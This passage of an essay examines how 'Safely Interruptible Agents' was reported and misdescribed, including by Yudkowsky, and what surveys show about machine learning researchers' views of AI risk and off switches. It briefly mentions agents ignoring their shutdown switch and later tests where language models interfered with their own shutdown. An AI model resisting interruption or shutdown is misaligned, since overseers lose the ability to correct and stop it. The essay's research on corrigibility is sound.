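Two months before that paper appeared, Yudkowsky blamed "uninformed media coverage" for the idea that Orseau and Armstrong had solved the general problem. But he summarized their method incorrectly in the same encyclopedia entry. He wrote that after an interruption, the learning algorithm should update itself "as if the agent had received exactly its expected reward from before the interruption".

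Orseau and Armstrong instead changed what the agent does during an interruption and left its rewards alone, so the warehouse robot can still learn that shutting down in the rain earns nothing. Under Yudkowsky's method, the robot would act as though the trip had gone as it expected, and would learn nothing from it.

He was describing something closer to Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards. Armstrong explained the difference in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*: "we change the policy, not the reward". Armstrong also showed how the two ideas are related. To make an agent indifferent to a change, its designers can give it a reward equal to the difference between what it expected before the change and what it expects afterwards. That difference is zero for an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which ignores the forced action when it estimates future reward, so the agent needs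 no compensation.

In the warehouse example, a rainy trip lowers ordinary Sarsa's value for going outside from 1 to 0.9. If the designers compensated the robot by adding 1 to its reward, which is the difference in reward between carrying a box and shutting down, the value would stay at the correct 1, as it does in Safe Sarsa. So Yudkowsky's version can have the same effect, though it isn't the method in the paper.

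He also wrongly called the algorithm "model-based", meaning that it plans with a model of the world. The term fits the paper's ideal agent, but Q-learning and Sarsa only keep a table of values. Neither mistake undermines his main complaint, because the paper does leave the general problem unsolved.

Yudkowsky had co-written "Corrigibility" and certainly didn't learn about the subject from Engadget. Yet he confused the same two methods as the TrustedReviews writer who thought the researchers would "tweak the AI's reward function". MIRI, where he worked, had even published an accurate summary on the day it announced the paper, explaining that the earlier work was about agents that don't mind programmers changing their goals, and the new work about agents that don't mind programmers changing their policies. The confusion most likely arose because the methods are closely related and share an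 author, and better headlines wouldn't have prevented it.

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, also compared the paper with the news. One told Armstrong that much of the press had treated the paper as a red button for turning off a rogue AI, which seemed inaccurate. The reader asked whether it was right that the method only keeps an agent from being distracted in a particular way during training, and doesn't make it indifferent to interruption.

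In "Safely Interruptible Agents", Orseau and Armstrong were trying to make an agent indifferent to interruptions, at least in what it learns. Someone who had noticed that the headlines exaggerated could easily go too far in the other direction and conclude that the paper was about less than it was.

Another reader on the forum pointed out that the agent must sometimes ignore its switch in order to learn, so nobody can rely on the switch as a failsafe. None of the eleven reporters had mentioned this. In the discussion, Armstrong acknowledged the difficulty and wrote that he and Orseau were still working on it.

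### Why "Concrete Problems" left out the extreme scenarios

All of these people already cared about AI safety. The coverage could have had a larger effect on the thousands of machine learning researchers who did not, by making the subject look silly to them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was aimed at those researchers, so the reasons for writing it are useful evidence.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that there had been "a great deal of public discussion" of accidents, much of it about extreme scenarios such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They seem to have been responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rather than to newspaper stories about the red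 button. They cite the book for the extreme scenarios, and the critics they cite, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, were responding to it, while they cite no news stories on the point.

Olah (2016) made the same complaint more briefly in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog. He wrote that AI risks had received a lot of public attention, but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". That discussion could include journalism, though his description fits philosophers at least as well.

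Amodei gave a fuller account that August, in a conversation that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked him how he had become interested in safety, and Amodei began with failures he had seen at work. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents did very well on similar recordings, but terribly on other accents or with background noise. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across papers that had little to do with one another. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to work on problems he could test on real systems.

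The timing also makes it unlikely that the red-button stories influenced "Concrete Problems", which has 170 references and appeared less than three weeks after the first story. The paper names two online writings by its own authors, both from 2015, as inspiration. It does cite both the off-switch game and "Safely Interruptible Agents", in a sentence in the side effects chapter that calls shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right".

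Earlier coverage had shaped what Amodei expected from reporters, but it doesn't seem to have changed what he thought the problem was. He told Baum that the media had understood the paper "actually pretty well, which surprised me a little bit", because he had expected stories about Terminators coming to kill everyone.

Amodei also reported that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper. He thought people like Etzioni had doubted the subject because it was vague and they couldn't see how anyone would work on it. If he was right, a list of experiments could persuade them, and better press coverage would have made little difference.

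### What machine learning researchers answered

A survey was under way when the kill switch stories appeared. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who answered (21%) did so between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so some replied before Business Insider's story of 3 June and some after it.

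Respondents each got a random selection of the questions, and one group read an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. When asked whether the argument points at an important problem, 11% said the problem wasn't real and 19% said it wasn't important. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% one of the most important in the field. Most took the argument seriously, but 63% thought working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems.

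Grace and colleagues didn't report the answers from before and after 3 June separately. Somebody with the data still could, but they would need to interpret any difference carefully, since people who answer a survey at once may differ from those who need reminding, and "Concrete Problems" and Russell's article in Scientific American also came out in those weeks.

A larger survey repeated the questions in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. Most questions again went to only some of the respondents.

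| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points at an important problem ("very important" in the 2023 report) | 34% | 41% |
| It points at one of the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |
| The problem is harder or much harder than others in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |

Researchers took the problem more seriously after seven years of headlines about killer robots, which counts against the idea that the headlines did lasting damage to its reputation among experts. But ChatGPT came out in between and probably changed more minds than any newspaper, so the headlines could still have done some damage. The respondents had also just read a summary of the argument, so their answers reflect what they thought of it after that explanation and can't be used to tell how they pictured the problem beforehand.

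Another question in the 2023 survey comes closer to that. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 10.7% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent", while only 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". So more than half thought that worried people had largely misunderstood the field. They may have been thinking of readers misled by the press, or they may have dismissed a serious argument because they had mostly met it in a silly form, but the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

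Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But they were sceptical about an idea that the off-switch papers rely on, that AI systems would pursue instrumental goals such as staying switched on. Asked which of eleven traits some leading AI systems would have by 2043, they rated "take actions to attain power", another instrumental goal, the least likely.

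### Who knew the term, and who would just turn it off

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Most (63%) had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and among academics the figure was 70%.

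Researchers can understand an idea without knowing the term for it, and 51% of those surveyed agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialists are also unfamiliar with many ordinary terms in their field. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

Field also asked people whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is very close to what a careless reader might have concluded from a kill switch headline. Overall, 35% agreed. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Some of that gap probably comes from the few safety researchers in the sample, who nearly all rejected the statement. The figures may have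 changed since Field published them in February 2025, because most of the reported tests in which language models interfered with their own shutdown came later.

With 111 volunteers, none of these percentages is precise. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship he had taken part in, and people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to respond. The link between knowledge and worry is also weak: knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

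Field also tested a piece of journalism. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts: an excerpt by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI. None of them clearly changed people's opinions more than the others. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Field had also picked the Wired article because it was mild and didn't mention extinction, so the experiment doesn't show how a story about Skynet would affect readers.

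### Headlines or unread papers

Field offered two explanations for the experts' unfamiliarity. Public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the concern, such as the Terminator, and few people discuss the technical literature, even among AI experts. These would affect researchers' beliefs differently. Researchers who learned about the concern from sensational coverage should have specific misconceptions, such as thinking the worry is about machines that become conscious and turn evil, while those who had never come across the papers should just be unfamiliar with the ideas in them.

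Field's figures on vocabulary suggest unfamiliarity with the terms more than mistaken ideas about them. The belief that people can always turn an AI off is a definite idea, but people could form it without reading the news, because almost every machine they have used can be turned off. Obama's joke about the power cord relied on the same intuition. If headlines had persuaded researchers that the whole subject was nonsense, 77% of Field's respondents probably would not have agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

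Some evidence supports the cartoon as well. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". But this expert blamed films and was describing other people's mistake. Conn had also noticed that speakers at four White House symposia on AI in 2016 insisted that nobody needed to think about advanced AI or superintelligence yet, then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias. Perhaps they were avoiding a label that the press had made embarrassing. They may equally have believed, as Amodei did, that the way to make progress was to study existing machines.

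The two explanations can also combine, since a researcher who sees a ridiculous headline has less reason to look up the paper behind it. The simplest way to find out how often this happened would be to ask people where they first heard of the problem, but neither Grace and colleagues nor Field reported asking.

On the present evidence, the gaps in experts' knowledge came more from not reading the papers than from lurid coverage. The literature was small and scattered, and much of it came from institutes outside mainstream machine learning. It was also hard enough that Yudkowsky misdescribed a central method. The headlines may even have brought "Safely Interruptible Agents" a few extra readers. El Mhamdi and colleagues had seen the stories about the big red button and, within a year, had extended the paper's theorems to several agents, though they didn't say whether they came across the stories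 or the paper first.
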